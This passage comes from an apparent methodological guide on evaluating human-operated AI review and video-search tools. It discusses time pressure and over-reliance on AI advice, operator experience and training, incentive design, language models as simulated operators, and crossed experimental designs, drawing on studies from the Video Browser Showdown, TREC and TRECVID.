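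An evaluator can avoid setting an arbitrary exchange rate between time and errors by adding the cost of the operator's time to the costs of misses and false alarms. In the previous section's example with 10,000 jobs and €500 per miss, mistakes cost €2,870 less with review tool B than with A. If the operator's time costs €60 an hour, spending about 17 seconds longer on each job with B cancels that saving.

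### How hurry changes the use of AI advice

Operators who are short of time can save some by accepting the tool's advice without checking it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The best medicine earned 1 point, a correct but second-best one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of puzzles, the second-best in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent, so always accepting its advice would have earned an average of 0.70 points per puzzle.

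In their second experiment, the researchers assigned 316 people either to a group with timers on the screen or to one without. One timer counted down the 20-minute session. The other allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, but participants could carry on. Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and others received no advice. A fourth group, which the table leaves out, received a random mixture.

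| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle without and with timers | Agreed with poor advice, without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 and 44 | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |

The last column shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, this share rose from 41 to 59 percent under time pressure. Some may have reached the same answer independently, but that alone would not easily explain the increase. The share rose less among people who had to answer first, and it did not rise among those who received a random mixture.

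Despite this, scores with AI advice hardly fell, while scores without it fell sharply. The benefit of advice shown with the puzzle was therefore 0.11 without timers and 0.23 with them. A company that tested only hurried operators would measure about twice the benefit, even though those operators were worse at resisting poor advice. The comparison might look very different if the AI were wrong more often, or if its few errors had very serious consequences. The group without timers was also under some pressure, because it had the same 20 minutes and the instructions asked everyone to treat as many patients as possible.

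Time pressure may also affect which errors people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure. The miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.0. Because both error rates rose, discriminability was lower, regardless of any change in the response criterion. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without one (88.3 percent).

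In their own experiment, Hua and colleagues limited viewing time rather than thinking time, showing 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, each participant gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. The researchers had truthfully told participants that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. The verdicts improved accuracy at every viewing time, and by more when viewing time was shorter. On average, though, participants did worse than the system would have alone, and their accuracy fell when its verdict was wrong.

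This is fairly good evidence that people rely more on advice when they have seen less for themselves. It is weaker evidence about catching errors, because each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. The participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the verdict, whereas a passport officer could.

Time pressure affects professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task with AI predictions at least two weeks later. Each time, half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' overall performance and reduced the effect of time pressure. But experts who had been right alone gave wrong estimates after seeing wrong predictions, at a rate of about 7 percent. These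 errors were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. The 7 percent may include some ordinary inconsistency, since experts can change their estimates between sessions even without advice.

Time pressure can also reduce reliance on an AI. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, studied people who answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A plausible explanation is that people keep their first answer when they have no time to take in the advice. The effect of time pressure on reliance may therefore depend on whether operators lose time for examining the case themselves or for considering the advice.

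Researchers sometimes assume that time pressure increases reliance on AI tools instead of testing whether it does. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of this reliance and tests it on two groups of 20 people building web applications, one with a one-hour limit and the other with four hours. Because earlier studies link time pressure to reliance, the researchers expect a valid measure to give the one-hour group higher scores. Higher scores in that group would support the measure, but they would not be independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

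The average effect also hides differences between people. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, participants who agreed most with poor advice in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, this group scored about 55 percent on hard, timed puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The pathologists with more professional experience depended less on the AI. A tool that works well for cautious operators under a tight time limit may therefore work badly for others.

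### Choosing a limit

The best starting point for a time limit is the time operators will have at work. In passport control, for example, Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Where no target exists, an evaluator can observe how long people spend on similar cases, or divide the working day by the number of cases each person must review. Experimenters sometimes set a tighter limit to make capable judges perform like weaker overseers, but someone choosing a tool for ordinary use needs a realistic limit.

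A pilot can then show whether the tasks suit that limit. A few people try the tasks with both tools and plenty of time, and the evaluator records how many succeed and when. If almost everybody succeeds well within the limit, the results can't show much difference between the tools. Hua and colleagues had this problem in their first experiment. Participants were unexpectedly good at matching faces without help, and the differences between time limits were not statistically significant, so the researchers reran the experiment with harder pairs of faces. Search contests can also become too easy. According to the Video Browser Showdown's *VBS 2025* page, all the search tasks that year could be solved, most of them very quickly.

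If the test is too easy, making the tasks harder is usually better than cutting the time limit below what operators will have at work, because a shorter limit may change how they use the tool. If almost nobody succeeds, the evaluator can add easier tasks but should keep some that operators fail. Silent defects may take a long time to find, and removing every task that operators cannot finish would hide that the job does not allow enough time to find these defects.

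Even a well-chosen limit shows only how the tools perform at that limit, so it is worth testing at least two others, such as half and twice the expected time. If one tool leads at all three, the choice does not depend much on the exact limit. If the ranking changes, the organisation has to find out how much time its staff will really get, including on busy days.

Evaluators cannot reliably get these results by running one long test and ignoring everything after the first two minutes, because people who know they have five minutes may start with a slow, thorough search that they would never attempt in two. Giving the same person several limits is also risky. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without timers. After working with timers, people kept much of their faster pace even in the periods without them, and the researchers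 found no significant rise in reliance on advice shown with the puzzle. For this reason, they used separate groups in their second experiment. An evaluator with too few people for separate groups could run the untimed trials first, but practice could then account for some of the difference between timed and untimed results.

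## Novices, experts and developers as operators

How much operators achieve within a time limit depends on what they already know. Someone who has used a search program for a year may find a scene in one minute that a newcomer can't find in five. Evaluators comparing tools therefore have to decide whose performance the results should describe. "Experts" is too vague, because it can refer to people with at least three kinds of experience.

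### Experience with the subject, the tool and the AI

The reviewer in the earlier example, who checks the new date filter in a billing report, could have three kinds of experience. If he has experience with the subject, he knows how to program and how invoicing works, so he may think at once to check the last day of the month. If he has experience with the tool, he knows how to open the lines that the display hides and which of the assistant's comments are usually worth reading. If he has experience with the AI he oversees, he has checked the coding agent's earlier work and may know that it often gets dates wrong.

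People often have one kind of experience without the others. An accountant who can program may know the billing rules but have never seen the tool or the agent's work. The tool's developer knows the tool thoroughly but perhaps nothing about billing. The developers who compete in the Video Browser Showdown know their own programs very well, and the contest has used much of the same web video for years. But few of them are likely to be surgeons, which could matter when the task is to find a particular moment in a video of an operation.

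The effect of experience with the AI is the hardest to predict. A reviewer can learn where to look, but may also look less carefully after a long run of sound work from the AI. What the reviewer learned also goes out of date. If the company replaces its coding agent, a reviewer who learned to check dates may keep checking them while the new agent makes mistakes with currencies. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists depended less on AI predictions, but that finding concerns experience with the subject, so it doesn't show how familiarity with an AI system affects reviewers.

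### What a test with each group can show

Developers come close to the best result anyone is likely to get with a tool, because they know all its functions and how to work around its faults. If they can't find a log entry with their own search tool, most other people probably can't either, so a trial with developers is an easy first check. Their results are only a rough guide to the best possible result when the task needs subject knowledge, because an accountant might spot a billing error that the review tool's developer would miss.

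Tests with novices show how much a tool helps people who haven't been trained to use it. This is useful to know about a tool that people seldom open, such as a log search that a manager needs twice a year after an incident. The results are much less informative about a tool that reviewers use every day.

Practised users who did not build the tool are usually the closest to the people who will work with it. According to the call for CBMI's 2026 session on video retrieval for beginners, a deployed system needs domain experts to operate it, not video retrieval researchers. The session is aimed at people with a solid IT background who don't know how the systems work internally. Tests with such people can reveal confusing controls, but not how a doctor would search surgical recordings.

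A new tool has no practised users, so the evaluator has to train some. When an organisation compares a new tool with the one its staff already use, reviewers may have worked with the old tool for three years and the new one for twenty minutes. This gives the old tool a large advantage that may disappear within weeks. To avoid this, the evaluator can recruit people who know neither tool, or train the staff on the new one until their performance stops improving.

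### Expert and novice results at the Video Browser Showdown

The 2024 Showdown had the same two sessions as the 2025 one, with developers as the experts and people new to the systems as the novices. The contest takes place at a multimedia research conference, so the novices may still have known a lot about video search.

The list of winners on the Video Browser Showdown website names the best system of 2024 for each type of task and each group:

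| Task in 2024 | Best with experts | Best with novices |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes on a theme | VISIONE | VISIONE |
| One scene, shown as a clip | PraK | VISIONE |
| Question about a video | VISIONE | diveXplore |
| One scene, described in text | Vibro | No novice task |

VISIONE, from a research institute in Pisa, won overall. It led on thematic search with both developers and novices as operators, but on the other two task types that both groups attempted, the leading system differed between the groups. PraK led only when its developers operated it, and diveXplore led only when novices did.

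In 2025, NII-UIT did best with expert operators and won overall, while VEAGLE, which uses eye tracking to guide the search, did best with novices. VEAGLE finished eighth of 17 overall, as Rossetto and colleagues report. Since the overall ranking combined each team's best novice and expert scores, VEAGLE's developers presumably scored well behind the leaders.

It is tempting to conclude that some tools suit novices and others suit experts, but the evidence for this is weak. Luck could produce different winners even if the tools had the same order of merit for both groups. The one agreement in 2024 doesn't prove much either. If each of the 12 systems had been equally likely to win each novice task, whatever its result with experts, the chance of at least one match in three task types would have been

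1 − (11/12)³ ≈ 23 percent.

The sessions also differed in their tasks. In 2024 only the experts searched for scenes described in text. In 2025 the novices searched for such scenes, while only the experts answered questions about videos and searched for scenes through a conversation with judges. The experts also searched underwater and surgical footage that year, whereas the novices searched only the varied web video. A system with good text search and poor tools for surgical footage could therefore do better in the novice session for reasons unrelated to ease of use.

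A system designed for novices does not necessarily do well in such a contest. VideoCLIP 2.0, which its developers presented in 2024 as a system for novices, finished 11th of 12 in the overall ranking that Rossetto and colleagues published. Developers produced half of that result, so it may be a poor measure of how novices did. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues later upgraded the system, again for novices, and named it VidBasys.

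Novices seem to have benefited from progress in search technology. According to the Video Browser Showdown's *Video Dataset* page, the time needed to find a scene shown as a clip fell from year to year even though the archive grew. It also fell in the novice session, except in 2020, when the organisers ran that session slightly differently. The people and the target scenes also changed each year, so better tools may not explain the whole improvement.

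The 2026 winners of the Video Browser Showdown were PraK, NII-UIT and Exquisitor, in that order, and the list has no novice award. The call for 2027 describes the developers-only rule as "like in previous years", which suggests that 2026 had no novice session either.

### Recruiting and screening operators

Where an evaluator can recruit operators depends on the experience the task requires. Willis and colleagues could recruit participants online because almost anybody can use a text box to search for a short scene. Finding a silent defect in billing software requires people who can read code, who are scarcer and more expensive. An organisation's own reviewers are often the best choice for its own decision, but they may know who built each tool or which one management prefers.

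A short test screens applicants better than asking them how skilled they are. The evaluator could ask each applicant what two small pieces of code do, then ask separately about experience with similar tools and with coding agents. A programming test can rule out people who couldn't do the job, but it can't identify the best reviewers, because programming skill is not the same as skill at finding an agent's defects.

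If the evaluator accepts only the best tenth of applicants, the results won't represent the staff who will use the tool. A helpful explanation on the screen may appear useless because the people tested didn't need it. Reporting how many people applied and how many passed lets readers judge how strict the screening was. If the workforce includes both junior and senior reviewers, the evaluator can recruit a set number of each and report their results separately.

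Participants recruited online can also paste the task into a chatbot, and the experimenter then measures a different joint system from the one intended. Supervised sessions largely prevent this, but they cost more and limit recruitment to people who can attend.

### Training and practice

People usually improve quickly with the first few tasks and more slowly afterwards. A curve that is often a reasonable approximation is

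time for task n = a + b ÷ n,

where a is the time that a fully practised operator needs and b is the extra time on the first task. Suppose that a simple log search has a = 110 and b = 40 seconds, while a more powerful one with many filters has a = 60 and b = 240:

| Task number | Simple tool | Powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 2 | 130 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 4 | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |
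| 10 | 114 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 50 | 111 seconds | 65 seconds |

A test with four tasks per person would give averages of 131 seconds for the simple tool and 185 for the powerful one, so the simple tool would look much better. But an operator is faster with the powerful tool from the fifth task onwards, and after 13 tasks has made up the time lost earlier. The simple tool is therefore better for a manager who searches the logs twice a year, while the powerful one is better for an investigator who searches them every day.

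An evaluator can check whether operators are still improving at the end of a session by giving each person the tasks in a different random order and plotting the results by position. Without the random order, good results on an easy final task could be mistaken for learning. Operators can also improve by learning things that won't help them at work. If all the seeded defects concern dates, reviewers will soon check the dates first, and their hit rate will rise without their getting better at reviewing code in general.

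Participants should get as much training as staff will receive. If new reviewers will get half an hour with the tool, participants should get about half an hour before the test. Everybody should have the same written or recorded instructions, because if a developer sits next to a novice and answers questions, much of the help credited to the tool may come from the developer.

Equal training time tends to favour the tool that people learn faster. The alternative is practice to a criterion, in which each person practises until they reach a set standard. This makes the trained operators more comparable, but the evaluator also has to report the training time, or readers can't tell a tool that takes three days to learn from one that takes an hour.

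A criterion also needs enough tasks to be reliable. If operators must solve four of five practice tasks, someone who can solve 90 percent of such tasks passes 92 percent of the time, but someone who can solve only half of them still passes 19 percent of the time. Allowing three attempts raises the weaker operator's chance of passing to 46 percent. Requiring eight of ten tasks lowers the weaker operator's chance on a single attempt to about 5 percent and leaves the stronger operator's almost unchanged, at 93 percent.

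Some people will never reach the criterion, and leaving them out can distort the comparison. If 20 people train on each of two tools, and all 20 pass with the first but only 12 with the second, a test of those who passed would compare everyone who used the first tool with probably the most able users of the second. It is safer to test all 40 and report the share who reached the criterion with each tool as a separate result.

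Training on the AI system needs separate planning. Operators can review a series of its past jobs and learn after each one whether the work was sound. The share of faulty jobs in this series affects how much they trust the AI when the test begins. If half of the practice jobs are faulty but only 1 percent of real jobs are, operators will probably enter the test more suspicious than real reviewers. A short series also can't reproduce years of working with an AI, during which people may lose some of their own skill.

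### Pay and incentives

Operators in a public contest want to win, but a reviewer with many more changes to check before a deadline may be less motivated. Pay can make test participants care about the result, but paying for each completed job encourages them to rush, and paying only by the hour gives them no reason to work quickly.

A bonus for each correct decision treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In an earlier example, a missed fault cost €500 and a false alarm €10, a ratio of 50 to 1. The bonus should not copy that ratio if faulty jobs are much more common in the test than at work, because people should flag more readily when faults are common. The earlier formula for the cheapest response criterion multiplies the number of sound jobs per faulty job by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. At work, where 1 percent of jobs are faulty, this gives 99 × 1/50, or 1.98.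 In a test where 20 percent are faulty, there are only 4 sound jobs per faulty job, so a miss should cost the participant about twice as much as a false alarm to give the same value.

The difference can be large. At a discriminability of 1.7, close to that of the two review tools in the earlier example, participants who responded perfectly to the two-to-one penalty would catch about 67 percent of faulty jobs. With an equal bonus for every correct decision, they would catch about 51 percent, even though they could tell good work from bad equally well. Participants won't follow the formula exactly, so the evaluator should explain the bonus with examples and check in a pilot that they understand it.

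### Language models as simulated operators

Recruiting, training and paying people is expensive, so replacing human operators with language models is attractive. Jäckl and colleagues tested this with agents that searched using PraK, the search engine its developers used to win the 2026 Showdown. On that year's tasks, the main difference was therefore who operated the engine. For 2024 and 2025, they compared the agents with each year's three best expert results, some of which came from other systems.

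Each of three agent runs found nine of the 11 scenes described in text. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run was faster than the fastest expert. With machine-written descriptions, the agents solved nearly as many of the 16 question-answering tasks as the experts, who solved 12 to 14. The agents matched or beat the best expert on eight of 13 thematic searches. They ran on a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode switched off, so a stronger model might do better.

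The agents, however, made different mistakes. On the text tasks they sent 59 wrong submissions, compared with 10 from the experts. In six cases, the component that planned the search submitted another moment from a video that the server had already rejected. On underwater and surgical footage, 154 agent runs failed. The target never appeared in the search results in 146 of them, and the agents overlooked it in the other eight. Researchers could therefore learn little from these agents about whether a new screen layout helps people notice things.

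The agents also used the tool differently from people. They received images and data directly from the search engine and could inspect more than 300 scenes in five minutes. Small thumbnails, badly placed buttons and eye strain did not affect them. They had the full description of a clip from the start, and the time taken to write it did not count. The researchers also tried four settings for the number of results per search and reported the best one for each task type, which slightly overstates the agents' performance.

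The agents did behave like people in one respect. They searched most often by describing a scene in words, which Jäckl and colleagues call consistent with human behaviour, citing a log analysis of the 2026 contest by Jäckl, Khan and colleagues (2026), *What Drove Success at the 15th Video Browser Showdown?* But similar actions and similar average scores are not enough for choosing between tools. Suppose people solve 60 percent of tasks with one tool and 50 percent with another, while simulated operators solve 55 percent with both. The simulation would match the human average but show no difference between the tools. Because the agents used only PraK, their results can't show whether they would rank several tools in the same order as people.

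An evaluator can check whether simulated operators can stand in for people by giving both tools to a small group of people and to simulated operators, on the same tasks, and comparing how much the choice of tool changes each group's results. Agreement would justify some use of simulation for similar tools and tasks, but it might not carry over to a very different interface. Repeated runs of one model also can't replace a varied group of people, because they show only how much that model's results vary by chance, not how a cautious reviewer differs from a careless one.

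Simulated operators are already useful for preparing a test. They can try every task many times overnight, which helps to find broken functions, ambiguous descriptions and targets that the search engine can't reach. They can also compare two versions of a search engine before people try the better one. Tests of code review need extra care, because a simulated reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may miss the same defects as the agent and approve code that a human reviewer is meant to reject.

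## Experiments that separate the tool from its operator

When each team in a contest operates its own tool, a high score may be due to the tool or to the person using it. Suppose one team averages 80 points and another 70. The operators may be equally good and the winning tool 10 points better. Or the winning operator may be 15 points better and the winning tool 5 points worse, in which case an organisation that buys the winning tool gets the worse one. Adding more tasks can't separate the two effects if each person keeps using the same tool, so the experimenter has to vary which operator uses which tool.

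### A baseline tool at every site

The remedy that takes the least work is to let each team keep its own tool but have all operators also use the same baseline tool. Suppose one team's operators score 60 with their own tool and 50 with the baseline, while another team's score 65 and 60. The first tool beats the baseline by 10 points and the second by only 5, so the first looks better despite its lower raw score.

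TREC's interactive track tried to separate the tool from its operator in 1997, at the sixth conference. Nine sites tested 12 search systems on six tasks, using a collection of 210,158 newspaper articles (Lagergren and Over, 1998). The baseline was ZPRISE, a search system from NIST. A typical task was to find as many different cases as possible of people breaking into computer networks. Recall was the share of the known cases that the operator's saved articles covered, and precision was the share of the saved articles that were relevant.

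Over (1997) explains in *TREC-6 Interactive Report* that each group also ran a local experiment to test its own hypotheses. At Oregon Health Sciences University, Hersh and Day compared ZPRISE, which accepts ordinary language, with a system that needs queries joined by words such as "and" and "or". Their operators had below-average recall overall but above-average recall with ZPRISE. Without the ZPRISE baseline, the poor overall result might have been blamed on weak operators. Hersh and Day concluded that ordinary-language search was better for this task.

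The comparison between sites was less successful. The choice of task had by far the largest effect on the scores, and differences between operators appeared only slightly more than half the time. An overall statistical test indicated that the 12 systems were not all equally good. But a test that corrected for the 66 pairwise comparisons found no significant difference between any two systems, so a buyer couldn't use the results to choose one.

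The method also assumes that anything particular to a site changes the baseline score as much as the score of the site's own tool. This fails if, for example, the staff explain their own tool more enthusiastically than the baseline. *Experiment Design and Results for the TREC-6 Interactive Track Pre-Experiment*, the NIST track's own record, describes how NIST and two universities tested the assumption beforehand. Rutgers supplied a system called RU-INQUERY, and City University in London supplied one called Okapi. All three sites installed both systems and the baseline, and 21 operators did one task with each. The researchers could then compare Okapi with RU-INQUERY directly at every site and check whether the indirect comparison through the baseline gave the same answer.

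The document concludes that its results give no strong support for the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, Okapi's precision was 0.03 higher than RU-INQUERY's in the direct comparison and 0.02 higher in the indirect one, which used City's results for Okapi and Rutgers's for RU-INQUERY. This close agreement was probably luck. The direct difference varied from −0.23 at City to 0.26 at NIST, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true difference ran from −0.59 to 0.64. An indirect comparison from the same data that instead uses Rutgers's results for Okapi and City's for RU-INQUERY puts Okapi 0.21 behind.

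A baseline also takes up a large share of each site's searches with a tool that nobody wants to evaluate, and the final comparison contains the random error of four averages instead of two. In 1998 the track switched to a design that supported comparisons only within a site (Over, 1998, *TREC-7 Interactive Track Report*), and NIST's *TREC-7 Interactive Track Guidelines* let each site choose its own baseline. These drawbacks and the previous year's inconclusive results are likely reasons for the change. The Oregon group repeated its comparison in 1998 with 28 experienced information professionals, who did equally well with both types of search.

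Video search has had even more trouble with baselines. *User Variance and its Impact on Video Retrieval Benchmarking* (Wilkins, Troncy and colleagues, 2009) reports that NIST always intended to have a baseline for TRECVID, but that the complexity of video search systems made this difficult.

### Giving every operator every tool

In a crossed design, every operator uses every tool, so a skilled operator raises the scores of all the tools, not just one. Since an operator can't usefully do the same task twice, the experimenter divides the tasks into sets and has operators use each tool on each set equally often.

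The usual arrangement is a Latin square, a grid in which each tool appears once in every row and once in every column. The table below contains two such squares for three tools, X, Y and Z. Operators 1 to 3 form one square and operators 4 to 6 form the other.

| Operator | First set of tasks | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |
| 4 | Z | Y | X |
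| 5 | X | Z | Y |
| 6 | Y | X | Z |

The same six operators use all three tools, and two operators use each tool on each set of tasks. If the third set is hard, it lowers each tool's average by the same amount.

The Latin square handles learning in the same way. Suppose the tools are equally good, but operators solve 50 percent of the first set, 60 percent of the second and 65 percent of the third because they improve with practice. If everyone used X first and Z last, Z would look 15 percentage points better than X. In the square, each tool comes first, second and third equally often, so all three average about 58 percent.

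Carry-over, in which using one tool changes how a person works with the next, is harder to deal with. The second square helps a little. In the first square alone, Y directly follows X twice but never directly follows Z, so anything people learn from X mainly benefits Y. The second square reverses each row of the first, so across both squares every tool directly follows every other tool twice. The TREC-6 pre-experiment used this pair of squares for the same reason.

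Balancing the order of the tools doesn't remove carry-over effects that are stronger in one direction than the other. In a hypothetical comparison of two code-review displays, one is plain and the other highlights every changed date comparison. Reviewers catch 70 percent of the faults with highlights, whether they use them first or second. With the plain display, they catch 50 percent if they use it first but 62 percent if they use it second, because they learned to check dates while using the highlights. The plain display then averages 56 percent, and the measured benefit of highlighting is 14 percentage points instead of 20.

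An evaluator can check for this by looking only at the first tool that each person used. In the example, that comparison gives the full 20 points. But it uses only half of the data, and because different people use the two displays, a difference in their skill could again look like a difference between the tools. A long break between tools can reduce carry-over, but reviewers may not forget a useful habit in two weeks. If carry-over is likely to be strong, as it was in the first timer experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, separate groups are safer but require more people.

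Task order matters too, since tiredness can make the last tasks look harder than they are. According to NIST's *Interactive Track*, a summary of the 1999 experiments, that year's design randomized the task order, so it needed at least 12 operators per site instead of eight.

A crossed design is also a poor way to test experts, because few people have a year of practice with three competing tools. The operators have usually had only a short training session with each, which favours tools that are quick to learn.

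### One search engine with three interfaces

Wilkins and colleagues ran a crossed experiment as part of TRECVID in 2008. They recruited 36 students and researchers, 12 each in Dublin, Glasgow and Amsterdam, most with little experience of searching for video. Each person did 12 tasks, four with each of three interfaces, and had ten minutes per task to save as many matching shots (continuous pieces of video between two cuts) as possible.

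All three interfaces used the same search engine, so only the display and the ways of browsing differed. One interface showed the best-matching shots in a grid. Another showed whole broadcasts in rows, each centred on its best shot. The third mixed more varied shots into the results and let people zoom into the surrounding video.

To compare the interfaces, the researchers put together two sets of results for each, one with the best result any operator had achieved on each task and one with the median result. They scored both sets with average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a list contains most of the correct shots and puts them near the top.

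| Interface | Best result on each task | Median result on each task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of shots | 0.0366 | 0.0123 | 3.0 |
| Rows of broadcasts | 0.0306 | 0.0077 | 4.0 |
| Zooming | 0.0366 | 0.0121 | 3.0 |

The best scores were three to four times as high as the median on the same interface. These differences were statistically significant, but the differences between interfaces were not. Wilkins and colleagues concluded that the choice of operators affects performance more than anything else and can hide a difference between tools.

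The ratios don't fully support the first of these conclusions, because the best result could come from a different person on every task. The 36 people did 432 searches, which is about six people for each combination of the 24 tasks and three interfaces. The table therefore compares the best of six results with their median, and the best will be higher even if all six people are equally skilled.

Rolling dice shows the effect. If six people each roll a die, the highest roll averages 5.6 and the median 3.5, although nobody is better at rolling dice. The ratio is 1.6. It rises when most scores are low and a few are high, which is common in hard searches. Suppose the scores of equally skilled people follow an exponential distribution, a standard model for such data, with an average of m. The best of six then averages

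m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 2.45m,

while the median averages about 0.78m, and the ratio is 3.1. The real scores may follow some other distribution, but chance alone could clearly produce a ratio of about three.

The ratio also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted correct shots among the first ten, the best results were only 2.0 to 2.6 times the median.

A fairer test of skill would use half of each person's tasks to identify the best operators and then compare the operators on the other half. Those who had been lucky would fall back towards the average. The study does contain other evidence that people worked differently. Two people doing the same task usually saved few of the same shots, and the Dublin group saved more shots than average while the Glasgow group saved fewer, though this doesn't show that the Dublin group searched better.

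The median score for the rows of broadcasts was 37 percent lower than for the grid, a gap that would matter to a buyer if it were real. But the scores varied widely and the researchers required strong evidence (a significance level of 0.01), so the experiment failed to show a difference between the interfaces. It did not show that they are equally good either. The operators rated the rows of broadcasts as the hardest interface to use and thought they had performed badly with it.

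Participants may also have favoured the interface from their own site in their ratings. Those in Glasgow thought they had done well with the zooming interface, which came from Glasgow, while those in Dublin and Amsterdam had no strongly positive view of their performance with any interface. Swapping tools between operators doesn't remove this kind of bias, so it is better to recruit people with no connection to any of the developers.

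Wilkins and colleagues suggest that contests partly avoid the problem of varied operators when each team uses an expert who helped build its system, because experts are then compared with experts. This may reduce the variation, but it brings back the original confound, since each expert operates a different tool.

### Several operators per tool and a fixed first query

If people can't switch tools, several operators per tool are better than one, because individual strengths and weaknesses partly average out. Schall and colleagues did this in a longer evaluation after the 2022 Showdown, with four operators each for vibro, CVHunter and Visione. The operators worked separately on 57 tasks, whereas the contest had included only ten of this type.

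The researchers also had every operator start with the same short description of the scene, written by contest experts. All three tools used AI models that match text with images. For the first 45 seconds, operators could browse or search with an image, but they could not change the text. This shows how well each search engine does with the same words, regardless of who types them.

Each search scored 1 divided by the position of the first image from the right video, so first place earned 1 and tenth place 0.1. Visione was clearly ahead on the opening query, with an average score of 0.183, compared with 0.138 for CVHunter and 0.108 for vibro.

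A fixed query covers only the start of the search and doesn't measure how well a tool helps people find better words. The queries also weren't always identical, because some operators made mistakes copying the text, and even a missing full stop could change the results. More importantly, an early lead didn't decide the outcome. Visione's operators relied mainly on text, while the other two groups used images much more. On the tasks that vibro's operators couldn't solve with the opening query alone, their own text queries averaged only 0.029 and their image searches 0.129.

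The table gives the final scores under the contest's formula. The right-hand column treats the four operators as a team that stops as soon as one of them finds the scene.

| Tool | Average score per operator | Score of the fastest of four |
|---|---|---|
| vibro | 73.0 | 87.9 |
| CVHunter | 72.6 | 85.8 |
| Visione | 73.4 | 78.8 |

The three tools are practically equal when judged by the average operator, with Visione slightly ahead, but Visione is significantly behind the other two when judged by the fastest of four operators.

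Scores varied widely between operators using the same tool. Converted to the scale of the averages, the operator totals that Schall and colleagues list ranged from about 61 to 82 with vibro, from 66 to 75 with CVHunter and from 69 to 76 with Visione. Removing vibro's best operator would lower its average to 70, the lowest of the three, and removing its worst would raise it to 77, the highest. Four operators per tool are therefore too few to rank tools this close. Each group also used only its own tool, so the averages can't separate the tool's effect from the operators'.

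Experience predicted scores poorly. One vibro operator had never used the tool or done this type of task, yet got the third-highest score of all 12. A colleague who had worked on the system and had done such tasks before got the lowest score. But CVHunter's least experienced operator also scored lowest among those using that tool.

### What the fastest of four rewards

A team score can differ from the average because it depends on whether the operators fail on the same tasks. For example, four operators might each solve 80 percent of tasks with either of two tools. If all four fail on the same tasks with the first tool, the team also solves 80 percent. If their failures are independent with the second, the chance that all four fail on a task is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, so the team solves about 99.84 percent.

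This appears to be much of what happened in 2022. On every task, at least one vibro operator succeeded. When one Visione operator struggled, the others usually did too. Visione's least experienced contestant failed more tasks than his teammates, but he was also the fastest of the four most often, so he was more useful to the team than his average suggests.

Schall and colleagues suggest that CVHunter is flexible enough for different people to get different results from it. This is a plausible explanation for the variety, but the four people may have had different habits and might have varied just as much with Visione. Separating these explanations would require an experiment in which the same people used both tools.

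Scoring a team by the fastest of its four members also gives great weight to one outstanding person. The best operator on the vibro team, whom the researchers call a "superuser", averaged about 82 on his own, higher than the score of Visione's whole team. If one member is nearly always the fastest, the team score measures little more than that person's ability.

An earlier experiment found the same benefit from combining operators. In July 2020, Rossetto, Gasser and colleagues compared two contest-winning tools, as reported in *On the User-centric Comparative Remote Evaluation of Interactive Video Search Systems*. Seven people used SOMHunter and eight used vitrivr, on 42 tasks. The researchers scored each person separately, then calculated what every possible pair would have scored. Many pairs would have scored far more than either member alone. SOMHunter's operators did better individually,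 but the best pair combined one operator from each group. Because the pair scores were calculated from individual results, they don't account for how real partners might share ideas or get in each other's way.

For an organisation that assigns one investigator to each incident, the 2022 results give no reason to prefer any of the three tools. An organisation that assigns several investigators at once can use team scores to choose a tool, but it needs scores from several teams because a single team may contain a superuser.

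### How many tasks would have separated the leaders

Schall and colleagues also used bootstrapping, which imitates running the experiment again with similar tasks, to estimate how much their ranking depended on the particular tasks. They drew 57 tasks at random from their 57, allowing repeats, added up the team scores and noted which team won. They did this 500 times.

The vibro team beat Visione in all repetitions but beat CVHunter in only 82 percent of them. The researchers then varied the number of tasks in each draw. The vibro team needed about 20 tasks to beat Visione in 95 percent of repetitions, but about 160 to beat CVHunter as often. That is nearly three times the number of tasks in the evaluation and 16 times the number of tasks of this type in the contest.

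Even 160 tasks would not have shown that vibro is the better tool. The procedure redraws the tasks but keeps the same 12 people, so the superuser is on the vibro team in every repetition. With enough tasks, researchers could be almost certain that these four people with vibro outperform those four with CVHunter, and still not know what would happen if the groups swapped tools. The estimate also assumes that the true gap between the teams is the observed 2.1 points. If it is smaller, researchers would need more tasks.

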